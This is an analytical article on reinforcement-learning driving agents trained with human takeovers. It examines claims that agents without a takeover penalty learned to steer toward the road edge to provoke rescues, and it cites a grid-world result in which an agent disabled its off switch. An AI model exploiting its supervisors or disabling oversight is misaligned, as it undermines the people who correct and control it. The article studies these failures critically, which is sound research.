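# Agents that drive toward road boundaries to provoke human takeovers in reinforcement learning

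## How does reinforcement learning with human takeovers work?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns to act by trial and error. When the agent is learning to drive, its errors can be crashes, so some researchers put a person in charge of the car during training. The person can override the agent and drive for one or more steps, which is called a takeover. The learning algorithm then uses the record of takeovers to improve the agent. This training is quick and fairly safe, but in some experiments the agent learned to head for the edge of the road because doing so made the person take over. How the agent can learn this depends on what it stores and what it maximises.

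### What a learning driver computes

Training runs in short steps, often several per second. At each step the agent receives a *state*, a list of numbers that describes the car's situation. In MetaDrive, a driving simulator common in this research, the list contains the car's steering angle, heading and speed, its distance to the road boundaries, directions toward the destination, and 240 distance readings that imitate a laser scanner. The agent responds with an *action*, which consists of one number for steering and one for acceleration or braking. Its *policy*, written π, is the rule that turns states into actions. Many policies choose actions partly at random, in which case π(a | s) is the probability of choosing action a in state s. On a gentle left bend, for example, a policy might have a 90 per cent chance of turning slightly left and a 10 per cent chance of holding straight.

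An ordinary reinforcement learner also receives a *reward* after each step, a number that scores what just happened. In *Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization*, Li, Peng and Zhou (2022) rewarded the conventional drivers in their MetaDrive experiments for forward progress and speed, with a bonus of 20 for reaching the destination. The agent maximises the sum of all future rewards, each multiplied by a *discount factor* γ, slightly below 1, for every step of delay. At γ = 0.99, which those experiments used, a bonus 100 steps away counts for about 37 per cent of its full value.

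The *value function*, Q(s, a), is the learned estimate of that discounted sum for taking action a in state s. Steering toward a parked lorry has a low Q several steps before any contact, because Q includes what happens after the action. Training alternates between making Q more accurate and shifting the policy toward actions with a high Q.

The algorithm corrects Q before the journey ends. It adds the reward for one step to the discounted estimate for the next step, r + γQ(s′, a′), and moves its estimate for the first step toward that total. This is called *bootstrapping*. Suppose the last step before the destination earns the bonus of 20, and ignore the smaller rewards. Once Q for that step is near 20, bootstrapping moves the estimate for the step before it toward 19.8, the one before that toward 19.6, and so on back along the road. A state with a high value, whatever the reason, raises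 the value of the actions that lead to it, so nobody has to mark the earlier steps as good.

The algorithm stores each step in a *replay buffer* and repeatedly draws random batches from it, so a single near miss can inform many updates. Learning from this buffer is *off-policy*, meaning that the actions can come from a person or an older version of the agent as well as from the policy being trained. The algorithm can use a human's swerve around a traffic cone like any other record of what happens when a car in that position swerves.

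### One training step

Li and colleagues named their takeover method Human-AI Copilot Optimization, or HACO. Its training loop is typical. Say the car is drifting toward the right-hand edge of the road. The agent policy πₙ proposes an action aₙ, a little more right. A person sits at a steering wheel, watches the scene on a screen, and either lets the agent carry on or presses a paddle beside the wheel and steers left, which is the human action aₕ. Write I = 1 for a takeover and I = 0 otherwise. The simulator then moves the car according to

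executed action = I · aₕ + (1 − I) · aₙ

Because I is always 0 or 1, either the agent or the human has full control at each step. The algorithm then stores the state, the agent's proposed action, the value of I and, if there was a takeover, the human's action. It updates its networks before the next step begins.

The agent keeps proposing actions while the human drives, so the buffer stores both what the human did and what the agent would have done in the same situation. The human's action is more informative because it moved the car, and the next state shows the result. There is no record of what the agent's proposal would have caused, since it was not executed.

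Later systems keep the same takeover loop but store and sample the data differently. In *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation* (PVP), Peng, Mo and colleagues (2025) put takeover steps and unassisted steps in separate buffers and draw equal numbers from each. Takeovers become rare as the agent improves, so in a single buffer the agent's own steps would far outnumber the human examples. Their driving agents sometimes failed to pull away at the start of a trip, although the person had shown them how several times, because that manoeuvre takes only a few steps. In *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots*, Peng, Liu and Zhou (2025) ran a two-buffer version on a four-legged robot and a wheeled delivery robot at one step every 0.2 seconds, and finished training within 15 minutes.

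Over many steps the human and the agent together behave like a third driver. This is the mixed policy, and the HACO paper defines it as

π_mixed(a | s) = πₙ(a | s) · (1 − I(s, a)) + πₕ(a | s) · G(s)

The first term covers the agent's actions that the human allows. In the second, πₕ is the human's policy and G(s) is the probability that the agent proposes an action the human will reject. For example, an agent near the right-hand edge of the road might steer left with probability 0.7 and right with probability 0.3. If the human replaces every steer to the right with a steer to the left, G(s) is 0.3 and the mixed policy steers left with probability 0.7 + 0.3 = 1. The car never goes over the edge, even though the agent still proposes steering toward it 30% of the time.

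Real supervisors react a moment after they see the car move, but this formula treats them as if they judge each proposed action before it takes effect. *Improving While Deployed* (2026), which trains a driving model on logged takeovers from real roads, compensates for this delay by shifting the recorded corrections earlier in half-second steps.

### Why people train this way

The first advantage of learning from human takeovers is fewer crashes. In the 2022 experiments, a safety violation was a collision with a vehicle or an obstacle. HACO training produced about 30 violations, while the nearest reward-trained competitor, a standard algorithm (soft actor-critic, SAC) with collisions subtracted from its reward, produced about 2,770. Li and colleagues describe the gap between HACO and the reward-trained agents as two orders of magnitude, which is right for the totals, but the runs had very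 different lengths. The same comparison can be made for H-DSAC, a more recent driving method that Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) built in *From Learning to Mastery* by combining PVP with a variant of SAC.

| Agent | Training steps | Steps driven by the human | Violations in training | Violations per 1,000 steps | Success rate when tested alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HACO (2022) | 30,000 | 8,316 | 30 | 1.0 | 0.83 |
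| SAC in the HACO experiments | 1,000,000 | none | 2,768 | 2.8 | 0.82 |
| H-DSAC (2025) | 50,000 | 14,800 | 32 | 0.6 | 0.83 |
| SAC in the H-DSAC experiments | 1,000,000 | none | 7,940 | 7.9 | 0.73 |

Per step, HACO's advantage shrinks to a factor of about three. The rest comes from needing far fewer steps to reach the same success rate, which is a real benefit but reflects faster learning more than cautious driving. Counting only the first 30,000 steps of each run would probably favour HACO by more, since an untrained agent crashes most. In the H-DSAC experiments, the advantage per step is about twelvefold. The two sets of results are hard to combine because the SAC figures differ by a factor of almost three between the papers.

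Results also vary with the person and the controls. When the PVP group ran HACO with a keyboard instead of a steering wheel, training took 40,000 steps and involved 130 crashes, the human drove 48 per cent of the time, and the trained agent reached its destination in only 14 per cent of test episodes. The group gives no spread for that last figure, which by its own convention means it comes from a single run, while HACO's original result comes from three runs.

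A drawback of this method is the amount of work the human has to do. HACO's supervisor drove 28 per cent of the steps in a session of about 50 minutes. The share can be much higher with robot arms. In *UniIntervene++*, Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026) tested HIL-SERL, an earlier takeover method, on five manipulation tasks. People controlled 54 per cent of training steps on average, and 77 per cent when the task was folding a towel. Their own system hands most of that work to automatic controllers.

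By 2025, Li, Wang and colleagues had also used the method outside simulation, training a full-size vehicle on the campus roads of Tianjin University among ordinary pedestrians, bicycles and cars. The policy started from scratch and ran ten times a second for 100,000 steps, a little under three hours of driving, while a person stood ready to take the wheel or the pedals. For the first 10,000 steps the car behaved almost at random and the person took over often. Takeovers then declined, jumped at around 50,000 steps when the researchers introduced more complex traffic, and declined again. By 80,000 steps the car completed the training route unaided, and it later drove a second route it had not trained on. These drives show that the procedure is feasible on a real road, but the paper gives no success rate over repeated trials, so it provides little evidence of the trained policy's reliability.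 Current robotics research also uses takeover training. In *Q-OIL* (2026), a supervisor takes over a two-armed robot whenever it gets stuck while pushing a bottle into the side pocket of a backpack.

### Training with a reward and without one

Some of these systems add human takeovers to ordinary reinforcement learning, so the learner has a measure of success separate from the supervisor's reactions. In *Human-in-the-Loop Deep Reinforcement Learning with Application to Autonomous Driving* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2021), 40 participants corrected a simulated car with a steering wheel. Their actions steered the car and served as examples to imitate, but the environment still issued rewards and the value function still estimated their sum. HIL-SERL also uses a task reward, as does the robot model in *π*0.6* (2025), where labels for the outcome of each attempt determine the reward and human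 corrections are optional.

HACO, PVP and H-DSAC have no such measure. They are reward-free, which means the algorithm receives no score for progress, arrival or collision and learns only from takeovers and the human's driving during them. The argument for omitting a reward is that nobody knows how to write a good one for driving. It would have to cover overtaking, yielding, emergency stops and negotiation with other drivers, and an agent can exploit any gap in it. Results from PVP modestly support this argument. When Peng and colleagues added the simulator's reward to their method, the success rate was 0.76, against 0.86 without it. However, crashes during training fell from about 77 to 30, and they ran the version with the reward only once.

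Without a reward, the bootstrapping target for each step is only γQ(s′, a′), the discounted estimate for the next one. A value function equal to zero everywhere would satisfy this rule perfectly, so the algorithm needs another source of nonzero values. In PVP, that source is the takeovers. At every takeover step, the algorithm pulls Q toward +1 for the human's action and toward −1 for the agent's overridden proposal. Bootstrapping then spreads these labels to the many steps at which nobody intervened. The result is a proxy value, a value function built from takeovers and demonstrations instead of a reward. HACO's update differs in form but also assigns a higher value to the human's action than to the one it replaced.

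Peng and colleagues' method relies heavily on treating the absence of a takeover as a sign that the agent's behaviour matches human preferences. That is reasonable when the person is attentive and the agent is competent. But the training data don't include the measures the researchers use to evaluate the agent, such as whether the car arrived. Without a reward, the agent has no separate record that the car left the road, or that it reached its destination only because someone else steered it there.

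### The driver in training and the driver in the test

Every crash count from training measures the mixed policy of human and agent. HACO has a proven upper limit on the risk of failure during training, which depends on the discount factor and three properties of the human: how often they take an unsafe action, how often they fail to stop an unsafe action by the agent, and how wide a range of actions they tolerate. The limit holds however badly the agent drives, so a training run without crashes is weak evidence about the agent.

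The goal is an agent that drives by itself, so researchers evaluate it in an unsupervised test, in which nobody can take over. Li and colleagues tested each HACO agent this way in 50 driving scenes that were not used in training. The success rates in the table come from tests of this kind. Lin and colleagues also reserve periods of training in which only the learned policy moves the robot, so that they don't mistake success with human help for competence.

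A supervised car can behave very differently from one the agent drives alone. The agent that steers right, toward the edge, with probability 0.3 never leaves the road under supervision. If the same agent drives alone and faces the same choice ten times in a row, the chance that it steers right at least once, with no one to correct it, is about 97 per cent.

As the takeover rate (the share of training steps the human drives) falls, the gap between the agent's own policy and the mixed policy of agent and human normally closes, because an agent that needs less rescuing behaves more like the mixed policy. For the rate to fall, the learning algorithm must favour actions that need no rescue. According to Li and colleagues, however, the proxy value in HACO evaluates the mixed policy rather than the agent's own. The value of steering toward the road edge therefore includes the human's recovery from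 it.

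## What did agents do when takeovers cost them nothing?

HACO normally counters this incentive by penalizing the agent for takeovers. Li and colleagues also trained an agent without the penalty, and in the unsupervised test it drove at the edge of the road and never reached its destination. They concluded that it had learned to exploit the person supervising it. A second group reports the same behaviour in a method built on HACO, and the PVP group describes a related failure. These agents clearly failed to learn to drive, but the evidence for why they failed is weaker.

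### HACO without its takeover cost

The full HACO agent looks for actions that make the following sum as large as possible:

Q(s, a) + H(π) − Q_int(s, a)

Q is the proxy value. H is the policy's entropy, which is higher when the agent's actions are more varied, so including it encourages exploration. When the person takes the wheel, the agent receives a *takeover cost*, a penalty that grows as its proposed action differs more from the human's. The last term, Q_int, is a learned estimate of discounted future takeover costs, and subtracting it discourages actions that lead to takeovers.

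Li and colleagues ran an ablation, an experiment that removes one part of a method to see what it contributed. They removed this last term, so the agent was no longer penalized for takeovers, and left the proxy value unchanged.

The experiment took place in MetaDrive, with 50 training scenes, 50 separate test scenes and one person supervising each run. The researchers placed moving vehicles, traffic cones and warning triangles at random in the scenes. Unlike the full method, the ablations ran only once, because human time was limited. The paper gives a training length only for the full method, which ran for 30,000 steps.

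| Measurement | Full HACO | HACO without the takeover cost |
|---|---|---|
| Test return | 349.25 | 84.77 |
| Test success rate | 0.83 | 0.00 |
| Collisions per test episode | 0.79 | 1.07 |
| Steps driven by the human | 8,316 | not reported |
| Takeover rate over the course of training | falling | not reported |
| Collisions during training | 30 | not reported |
| Maps of the learned proxy value | four scenes | not reported |

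Li and colleagues report that without the takeover cost, the agent "drives directly toward the boundary" and consistently leaves the road. Its test return (the simulator's reward added up over a test drive) was about a quarter of the full method's, so it probably covered some distance before failing.

That description is the only direct evidence of where the car went. A success rate of zero means the car never arrived, which could also happen if it stopped or got stuck. The collision figure doesn't show where the car went either, because it leaves out road departures.

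The full method is unlikely to produce such a result by chance, since its success rate had a standard deviation of only 0.04 across the three runs. But HACO can fail badly even with the takeover cost in place. In Peng and colleagues' keyboard experiment, it succeeded in 14 per cent of tests. A second run of the ablation would have helped to rule out an unrelated training failure.

The most important missing number is the ablated agent's takeover rate during training. Li and colleagues say this agent learned to make the human take over "all the time", but all its published figures come from testing. They could have calculated the rate by averaging the takeover indicator I, which the algorithm stores at every step, and they did plot it for the full method, where it fell. Without the rate for the ablated agent, a reader can't tell whether the human drove 30 per cent of the steps or 90 per cent,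 or whether the share rose as the agent learned.

### A repeat with nearly the same numbers

*HAIM-DRL* (Huang, Sheng and colleagues, 2024) extended HACO to reduce how much the car disturbs the traffic behind it. It kept the proxy value and the takeover penalty and added a second penalty for this disturbance. When the car's acceleration crosses a set threshold, a standard traffic model predicts how the speeds of the following vehicles will change, and the method penalizes the agent accordingly. The supervisor, a driver with seven years' experience, drove about 26 per cent of the time in the full method's three runs of 30,000 steps.

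The group also trained one agent without the takeover cost. It had a test return of 82.0 and a success rate of 0.02, or one arrival per 50 test drives, compared with 354.34 and 0.85 for the full method. Huang and colleagues report that this agent, too, tended to drive straight toward the boundary. The penalty for disturbing traffic apparently remained in place but did not prevent this. Like the HACO paper, theirs reports no takeover rate for the ablated run.

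This looks like a replication with a different supervisor and a slightly different algorithm, but the results are closer than one would expect from two separate sets of experiments with people. Test returns in the three ablations that both papers report differ by only 1.0, 1.8 and 2.8 points, whereas three runs of the full HACO method in one laboratory had a standard deviation of 11.45 points. The collision figures in the ablations differ by at most 0.02, and both papers report a success rate of exactly 0.397 when the supervisor took over less often.

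Many things can vary between training runs of this kind, including the traffic, the networks' initial settings and when a person decides to take the wheel. A close match in one ablation could easily be a coincidence, but close matches in all three are harder to attribute to chance. Outside the ablations, the papers also report identical figures, including the standard deviations, for constrained policy optimisation, a reinforcement learning algorithm with safety limits.

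Huang and colleagues note that their findings agree with HACO's but don't discuss how close the numbers are. How the match arose affects how much the second result adds, but it can't be determined from the numbers alone. Two independent runs would make an unrelated training failure a much less likely explanation, but these two don't have the variation that independent runs normally show. Until someone repeats the ablation with new supervisors and publishes each run, it is safer to count the two papers as one observation.

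### Rewarding the agent when the human drives

Peng and colleagues also encountered the problem while designing PVP. They considered treating human approval as an ordinary reward, with +1 for the human's action during a takeover and −1 for the action the agent proposed. The −1 reward doesn't work with bootstrapping, because the overridden action has no recorded next state, and trying it on a real road to get one could be dangerous.

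With no penalty for takeovers, the agent was left with only the +1 reward for each step under human control. In a preliminary experiment, the policy "fails to learn anything", no matter how much the human drove. Peng and colleagues explain that the agent can earn +1 at every step by always misbehaving, because the human then never gives back control.

Such a reward makes good driving the worst possible strategy. With a discount factor of 0.99, the agent's total is 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 100 if the human drives forever, and zero if the agent drives so well that the human never takes over. An agent that maximised this reward would keep the human driving as much as possible.

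The experiment therefore shows a risk in rewarding takeovers directly, but in HACO's ablation, Li and colleagues never rewarded their agent for being rescued. If the agent did favor takeovers, that preference must have come from how the algorithm learned its proxy value. The PVP result makes this more plausible but doesn't demonstrate it.

Peng and colleagues describe the experiment very briefly, without naming the simulator or giving a success rate, takeover rate or number of runs. They observed that the agent failed to learn, and they attribute this to constant misbehaviour. But dropping the −1 also left the agent without any direct signal that its overridden actions were wrong, which could also explain the failure. The finished PVP method doesn't use this reward.

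### Observations and warnings

Later papers mention the problem as if it were well established, which makes the evidence seem broader than it is. *Trustworthy Human-AI Collaboration* (Huang, Sheng and Chen, 2024) introduced PE-RLHF, a method for supervisors who make mistakes. When a person takes over, the algorithm compares the human's action with a rule-based driver's and carries out whichever has the higher estimated value. The paper warns that, if takeovers are unrestricted, the agent might choose to violate the road boundary and so require frequent takeovers.

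The idea that agents will provoke takeovers when these cost them nothing is a prediction that draws on earlier work, including HACO. Experiments with PE-RLHF tested different combinations of traffic rules and both professional and amateur supervisors. The success rate fell from 0.85 to 0.73 without any traffic rules. These tests changed the help the agent received but not its takeover cost, so they don't show what agents do when that cost is removed.

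HAIM-DRL also cites a 2023 paper by Wu and others in support of the claim that agents without a takeover cost head for the boundary. PE-RLHF summarizes that paper's method as adjusting how much it relies on human actions according to how much better they seem than the agent's own. This matches the method in Wu and colleagues' 2021 preprint, where the agent imitates a human action more strongly if the value function assigns it a higher value than the policy's own action.

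That method also uses an ordinary reward, and the preprint's account of the algorithm does not describe an agent provoking a takeover. The citation is therefore not enough evidence that the behaviour also occurred in their work.

In the HAIM-DRL paper, Huang and colleagues report that their ablated agent drove toward the road boundary. They also speculate that agents might leave the road on purpose to trick the human into taking over, but they describe no experiment that tested whether they do.

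### Was the agent exploiting the human?

Li and colleagues write that an agent may learn to "deliberately abuse" the human's help. In everyday language, a person who deliberately swerves to get help foresees that someone will help and swerves for that reason. The HACO experiments don't test whether the agent foresees help. Its policy maps the current state directly to an action, without first working through possible futures. The state components Li and colleagues list don't include whether a supervisor is present.

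The agent's behaviour in the test doesn't reveal an intention either. The listed state is the same with or without a supervisor, so the agent would respond the same way in both cases. An agent that had come to rely on rescue would be expected to drive off the road when unsupervised, but so would one that had never learned to steer.

Agents could have learned to provoke takeovers without intending to. Training may have given a high value to states near the road edge because takeovers followed them, and then shifted the policy toward actions that reach those states. The result would be a *provoked takeover*, meaning one caused by behaviour the agent learned because takeovers raise its value estimate. An agent could learn this without any concept of a human supervisor, much as it could learn to use a slope to gain speed without any concept of gravity. The evidence does not show that agents acted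 "deliberately", but training may still have rewarded the behaviour.

A simpler explanation is that the agent was learning to drive from the takeover cost. The cost depends on how far the agent's action differed from the human's, so it indicates which actions were wrong. Q_int also passes the cost back to earlier steps, including the actions that carried the car toward the edge before the human reacted. Removing the cost removes this information. The agent might then reach the road edge because it hadn't learned to turn away in time, even if it gained nothing from being rescued.

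Other results in the HACO paper show that an agent can fail in much the same way without any incentive to provoke takeovers. Li and colleagues trained one network to copy about 36,000 recorded steps of human driving, with no takeovers. It had a test return of 101.63, a success rate of 0.01 and 1.00 collisions per episode, close to the ablated agent's 84.77, 0.00 and 1.07. HG-DAgger lets a person take over but trains the agent only to imitate the human's actions, so it has no value function for takeovers to raise. Its success rate was 0.04. The ablated agent could therefore have scored as it did simply because it had not learned the task.

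An experiment with PVP suggests that randomness in an agent's policy can also send it toward the roadside. When Peng and colleagues made PVP's policy partly random, like HACO's, supervisors complained that the car swung about and would suddenly head toward the "side road", which presumably means the edge. In the CARLA driving simulator, the human drove 12,300 steps, compared with 6,600 for the usual version, and the success rate fell from 0.73 to 0.20. Peng and colleagues attribute this to the randomness. PVP has no takeover cost, so the results can't rule out provoked takeovers, but they show that swerving and frequent takeovers alone are weak evidence of exploitation.

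The same group also tried a value rule much like HACO's inside PVP, again without penalising takeovers. This agent completed 62 per cent of the route on average and reached the destination in 27 per cent of tests. These results suggest that combining this kind of value rule with unpenalised takeovers is not always enough to send a car off the road. The comparison with HACO is imperfect because the simulator, data sampling and policy all differed.

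Peng and colleagues blame the agent's poor performance on values that could grow without limit, which led it to copy the human's most extreme actions. A supervisor's emergency correction may involve hard steering, and an agent that steers hard at the wrong moment will leave the road. HACO's value rule doesn't limit values either, so the same problem could have contributed to its failure.

Li and colleagues' explanation also has some support. Their ablated agent still had some information about its mistakes, because the proxy value continued to lower Q for every proposal the human overrode. Driving directly at the boundary is also only one of the ways a poor driver can fail. In HAIM-DRL, agents trained purely to imitate recorded human driving hardly moved forward, and when Li and colleagues applied a constant penalty for each takeover, their agent stayed at its starting point. Incompetence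 would be a less convincing explanation if the ablated agent headed for the edge on straight roads with a clear lane ahead, but Li and colleagues don't report how often it headed for the edge or on what kinds of road.

The missing takeover rate would help, but a high rate alone would be ambiguous because an incompetent driver also needs frequent takeovers. A rate that rose during training would be stronger evidence, since it would mean that learning was making takeovers more frequent. The proxy values would be more direct evidence. For the full method, Li and colleagues plotted the value with the car at different points on the map and found low values around traffic and cones. The same plot for the ablated agent would show whether it valued the road edge above the middle of its lane.

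Exploitation is a plausible explanation for the HACO result, but the loss of a useful training signal could also have contributed, and the experiment doesn't separate the two. Exploitation could have played a part only if training credited the benefit of the rescue to the actions that took the car to the edge.

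## Why does a free takeover make the road edge worth approaching?

An agent heads for the road edge if its value function ranks the actions that lead there above those that keep the car in its lane. When takeovers carry no penalty, this ranking can arise because the training signal rewards steps that the human drives, or because the human is better than the agent at finishing the route.

### Two worked examples

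The numbers in both examples are invented. Suppose a car is in the middle of its lane and every step of good driving earns a reward of 0. If the agent drifts right, the car reaches the edge in one step, which also earns 0. The human then drives for five steps, each earning the agent +1, and hands back control in the middle of the lane. Peng and colleagues tried this kind of reward for human-driven steps while designing PVP, but abandoned it.

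With a discount factor of 0.99, one drift and the rescue that follows are worth

0.99 + 0.99² + 0.99³ + 0.99⁴ + 0.99⁵ ≈ 4.852

Six steps after the drift began, the agent is back where it started and can drift again. Each repeat is worth 0.99⁶, or about 0.94, times as much as the one before, so drifting forever is worth

4.852 / (1 − 0.99⁶) ≈ 82.9

Driving well forever is worth 0.

The agent can discover the endless cycle gradually. A single accidental drift followed by perfect driving is worth 4.85, so the first rescue makes drifting look better than staying in the lane. But once the agent drifts regularly, staying in the lane for one more step before the next drift is worth 0.99 × 82.9 ≈ 82.1, only 0.8 less than drifting at once. Learned values can easily be wrong by 1 per cent, and an error of that size could hide the preference for drifting or reverse it.

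Suppose instead that the agent earns 1 for reaching the destination and 0 otherwise. The human finishes the route 95 per cent of the time and the agent 20 per cent. If the human keeps the wheel after taking over, a takeover raises the agent's expected reward from 0.20 to 0.95. Provoking one is therefore the better choice during training, even though the reward measures what the designers want.

The gain from a takeover shrinks as the agent improves. Approaching the edge is also risky, because the human may react too late. If a failed rescue earns 0, approaching the edge raises the agent's expected reward only when the chance of a rescue is higher than the agent's success rate divided by the human's.

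| Agent's own success rate | Gain from handing over to a human who succeeds 95% of the time | Chance of rescue needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 75 points | 21% |
| 50% | 45 points | 53% |
| 80% | 15 points | 84% |
| 90% | 5 points | 95% |
| 95% | none | 100% |

Trained agents can come close to human drivers in skill. *Safe Driving via Expert Guided Policy Optimization* (2021), an earlier paper from the HACO group, reports that a human expert succeeded in 95 per cent of 20 drives. An agent trained under human supervision for 15,000 steps on a single map succeeded in 90 per cent. In the HACO experiments, the human succeeded 98 per cent of the time and the trained agent 83 per cent. Both methods penalized the agent for takeovers, so these figures show the difference in skill but not the effect of a free takeover.

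Rescues also take time. If a detour to the edge adds five steps to the trip, discounting reduces the human's 0.95 to 0.95 × 0.99⁵, or about 0.90. An agent that already succeeds 90 per cent of the time would gain almost nothing from the detour. Li and colleagues note that their human experts typically slowed the car to rescue it, which would make the detour even less attractive.

However, the gain disappears only if the agent learns to drive. An agent that hands over early in every trip gets little practice on the rest of the route. It can still learn from the human's stored driving data, so its early dependence on rescue may not be permanent when there is a real task reward.

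Both calculations include the human's help in the value of drifting. A learning algorithm reproduces them only if its value estimates also include that help.

### How HACO updates its proxy value

HACO trains Q by making a quantity called the loss as small as possible. The loss is the sum of two terms. One of them, the takeover term, compares two actions in the same state:

I · [Q(s, aₙ) − Q(s, aₕ)]

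Without a takeover, I is 0, so the term is also 0. During a takeover, the algorithm reduces the term by lowering Q for the agent's proposal aₙ and raising it for the human's action aₕ. The term depends only on the difference between the two values. Adding 100 to both would leave it unchanged, so it ranks actions within a state but doesn't measure whether the state itself is good to be in.

The other term does the bootstrapping:

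[y − Q(s, â)]², where y = γ · E[Q(s′, a′) − α log πₙ(a′ | s′)]

Here â is the action that moved the car, whether the agent or the human chose it, and s′ is the state that followed. E is the average over next actions a′ drawn from the agent policy πₙ. The α term is the entropy bonus. The algorithm computes the target y from a slowly changing copy of Q to keep y steady.

An ordinary learner would add a reward r to y. HACO has no reward, so in the long run only the takeover term and the entropy bonus push its values away from zero.

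Li and colleagues don't draw this conclusion, but it follows from their equations that the two terms together act like a reward for human driving. Consider an exact table, which stores a separate Q for every pair of state and action. During a takeover, the human's action appears in both terms, and its share of the loss is (y − Q)² − Q. This is smallest when Q = y + ½. Leaving out the entropy bonus gives

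Q(s, aₕ) = ½ + γ · E[Q(s′, a′)]

An ordinary learner given a reward of ½ for every step the human drove would arrive at the same equation. The agent's overridden proposal never moved the car, so it appears only in the takeover term. Nothing in the table counteracts the downward push on the proposal's value, so that value falls with every update.

This hidden reward depends on how heavily HACO weights the takeover term. Li and colleagues adapted the term from conservative Q-learning (CQL), a method for learning from stored data, and they list a "CQL loss temperature" of 10 among their settings. If that number multiplies the term, the hidden reward is 5 per step instead of ½. In the road-edge example, even a reward of ½ makes endless drifting worth about 41.5, compared with 0 for good driving without takeovers.

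However, the target y uses the agent's own next action, so the credit for five human-driven steps adds up only if the agent's policy would also choose the human's actions in those states. Training pushes the policy toward those actions because the takeover term raises their values.

### From the takeover back to the approach

Dividing the drift into three positions helps show how credit could reach the drift itself. The car starts in the middle of the lane, moves halfway to the edge, and then arrives beside it. At the first two positions, the agent steers right and the human hasn't yet reacted. These steering actions are *approach actions*, which move the car toward the edge before the takeover. Beside the edge, the agent proposes steering right again, but the human takes over and steers left.

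The takeover term directly changes action values only beside the edge, where it lowers the value of "right" and raises the value of "left". It doesn't directly change the values of the approach actions, because no takeover was in progress when the agent took them (I = 0). Those values change through bootstrapping, which depends on the estimated value of being beside the edge.

Suppose that beside the edge, "left" has a value of +1 and "right" a value of −1. If the agent policy still steers right there 90 per cent of the time, the average value is 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8. Bootstrapping then moves the value of the halfway action toward 0.99 × −0.8 ≈ −0.79, which makes the approach less attractive, as it should. But the agent also learns from the takeover to prefer "left" beside the edge. Once it steers left there 90 per cent of the time, the same calculation gives +0.79, and bootstrapping makes the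 approach more attractive.

Lowering the value of the action that triggered the takeover therefore doesn't necessarily lower the values of the actions that approached the edge. It affects them only while the agent's policy is still likely to choose the triggering action. The update published in PVP removes even that effect, because it uses the highest next-action value instead of an average. If the human's action has a value of +1 and the overridden action has −1, the update passes only the +1 back to the earlier actions.

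In ordinary reinforcement learning, a state should gain value once the agent knows how to recover from it, because a car that recovers is about as well off as one that never drifted. HACO can even make the edge look better than the lane, since its labels exist only where a human took over. Steering left beside the edge has therefore earned credit that holding the middle of the lane has not.

Two things weaken this effect in an exact table. First, humans also drive in the middle of the lane before they hand back control, so lane-keeping receives some credit too. The hidden reward for lane-keeping is half the share of stored lane-keeping steps in which the human was driving. In the road-edge example, that share would have to be about 83 per cent for lane-keeping to match endless drifting. Second, the credit at the edge fades as the agent learns to steer back without help, because the buffer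 fills with records of the same action without a takeover.

The method depends on value travelling backward in this way. Li and colleagues include the entropy bonus partly so that the agent visits states with a high proxy value often enough for that value to reach earlier states. In PVP, labels on the takeover steps alone were not enough to teach the agent to drive. When Peng and colleagues switched off bootstrapping, its success rate in MetaDrive fell from 0.86 to 0.22, although they ran the reduced version only once.

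The timing of human takeovers makes it harder to correct the agent's approach to the road edge. *Q-OIL* used records of real takeovers to calculate the ratio between the value of the agent's chosen action and that of the best available action. The ratio was nearly the same whether or not people took over at that step. The takeovers differed from other steps in that progress had stalled or reversed over the preceding steps. The action blamed for a takeover may therefore be no worse than several earlier actions that were not blamed.

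*ReF-HIL* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a training method for robot arms, extends the correction backward by lowering the relative value of up to ten of the robot's actions before each takeover. At ten steps per second, this covers up to one second of behaviour. HACO's proxy value does not correct the actions before a takeover, and the ablation removed the takeover cost, which could have done so.

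The exact table explains only part of the result. An agent that had learned to steer left beside the edge would weave between the lane and the edge in the unsupervised test but stay on the road. Li and colleagues report that their agent consistently drove off the road. Either the agent favored approaching the edge while it still could not reliably steer back, or the failure had another cause.

Some of the paper's own evidence suggests that takeovers don't always make nearby states valuable. The value maps for full HACO show low values around traffic and cones, and what the paper describes as a virtual boundary at an intersection where the edge of the path was unclear. If takeovers always raised the value of nearby states, some of these areas should have had high values. The maps are relevant because the full method trains Q with the same loss as the ablated version, but the two agents would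 have collected different data.

PVP is another difficulty for this account, because it does not penalize takeovers either, yet its agents usually reached their destination. The hidden reward is therefore not enough by itself to send every agent off the road. The human drove 37 per cent of PVP's training steps, which may have included enough ordinary lane-keeping to spread the credit more evenly. PVP's bounded labels may also have helped.

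### Does the proxy value measure the mixed policy?

Li and colleagues instead argue that the failure occurs because Q represents the value of the mixed policy. This explanation matches the human-competence example above, in which handing over was worth 0.95. But the published update draws the next action a′ from the agent policy, not the mixed policy.

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, analyse this distinction mathematically. They study agents whose chosen actions may be replaced by others before execution, and they mention a supervisor who stops an autonomous car from leaving the road as an example. Their analysis compares two ways of choosing the next action for bootstrapping:

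- The *virtual* target is r + γQ(s′, a′), with a′ drawn from the agent's own policy.
- The *empirical* target has the same form, with a′ drawn from the actions that would actually be executed, including replacements.

The empirical target provably gives the value of the policy that really controls the environment, which is the mixed policy when humans take over. If the values instead satisfy the virtual target's equation and the policy always chooses the action with the highest value, the policy is optimal for an environment in which the supervisor never replaces an action.

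The empirical and virtual targets differ greatly in the competence example. Beside the edge, the agent would keep steering right and crash, while the human would steer left and probably finish the route. The empirical target for approaching the edge is about 0.95, while the virtual target is the value of steering right, which is 0 if the table contains the true outcome.

Langlois and Everitt also tested both versions of Sarsa, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. In one small grid world, a supervisor could stop the agent from moving unless the agent first disabled an off switch. After 100 million training steps, the version with the empirical target disabled the switch, while the version with the virtual target did not. Individual runs of the virtual version departed from the theory by fluctuating between strategies late in training, which Langlois and Everitt attribute to instability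 from a fixed learning rate.

In these experiments, overrides reduced the agent's reward, so an agent that took them into account learned to avoid them. A human rescue instead increases the chance of arrival, so the same mathematics implies that an agent trained with the empirical target would seek rescues. The experiments did not test helpful overrides.

HACO uses a virtual target. With an exact Q table and an ordinary reward, this target would evaluate the agent's own driving after the current step, so Li and colleagues' explanation does not follow from their equation. Learning from stored human actions is also not enough to make Q a measure of the mixed policy. A stored action, such as steering left, shows where that action takes the car, but the target still depends on what the agent would do next.

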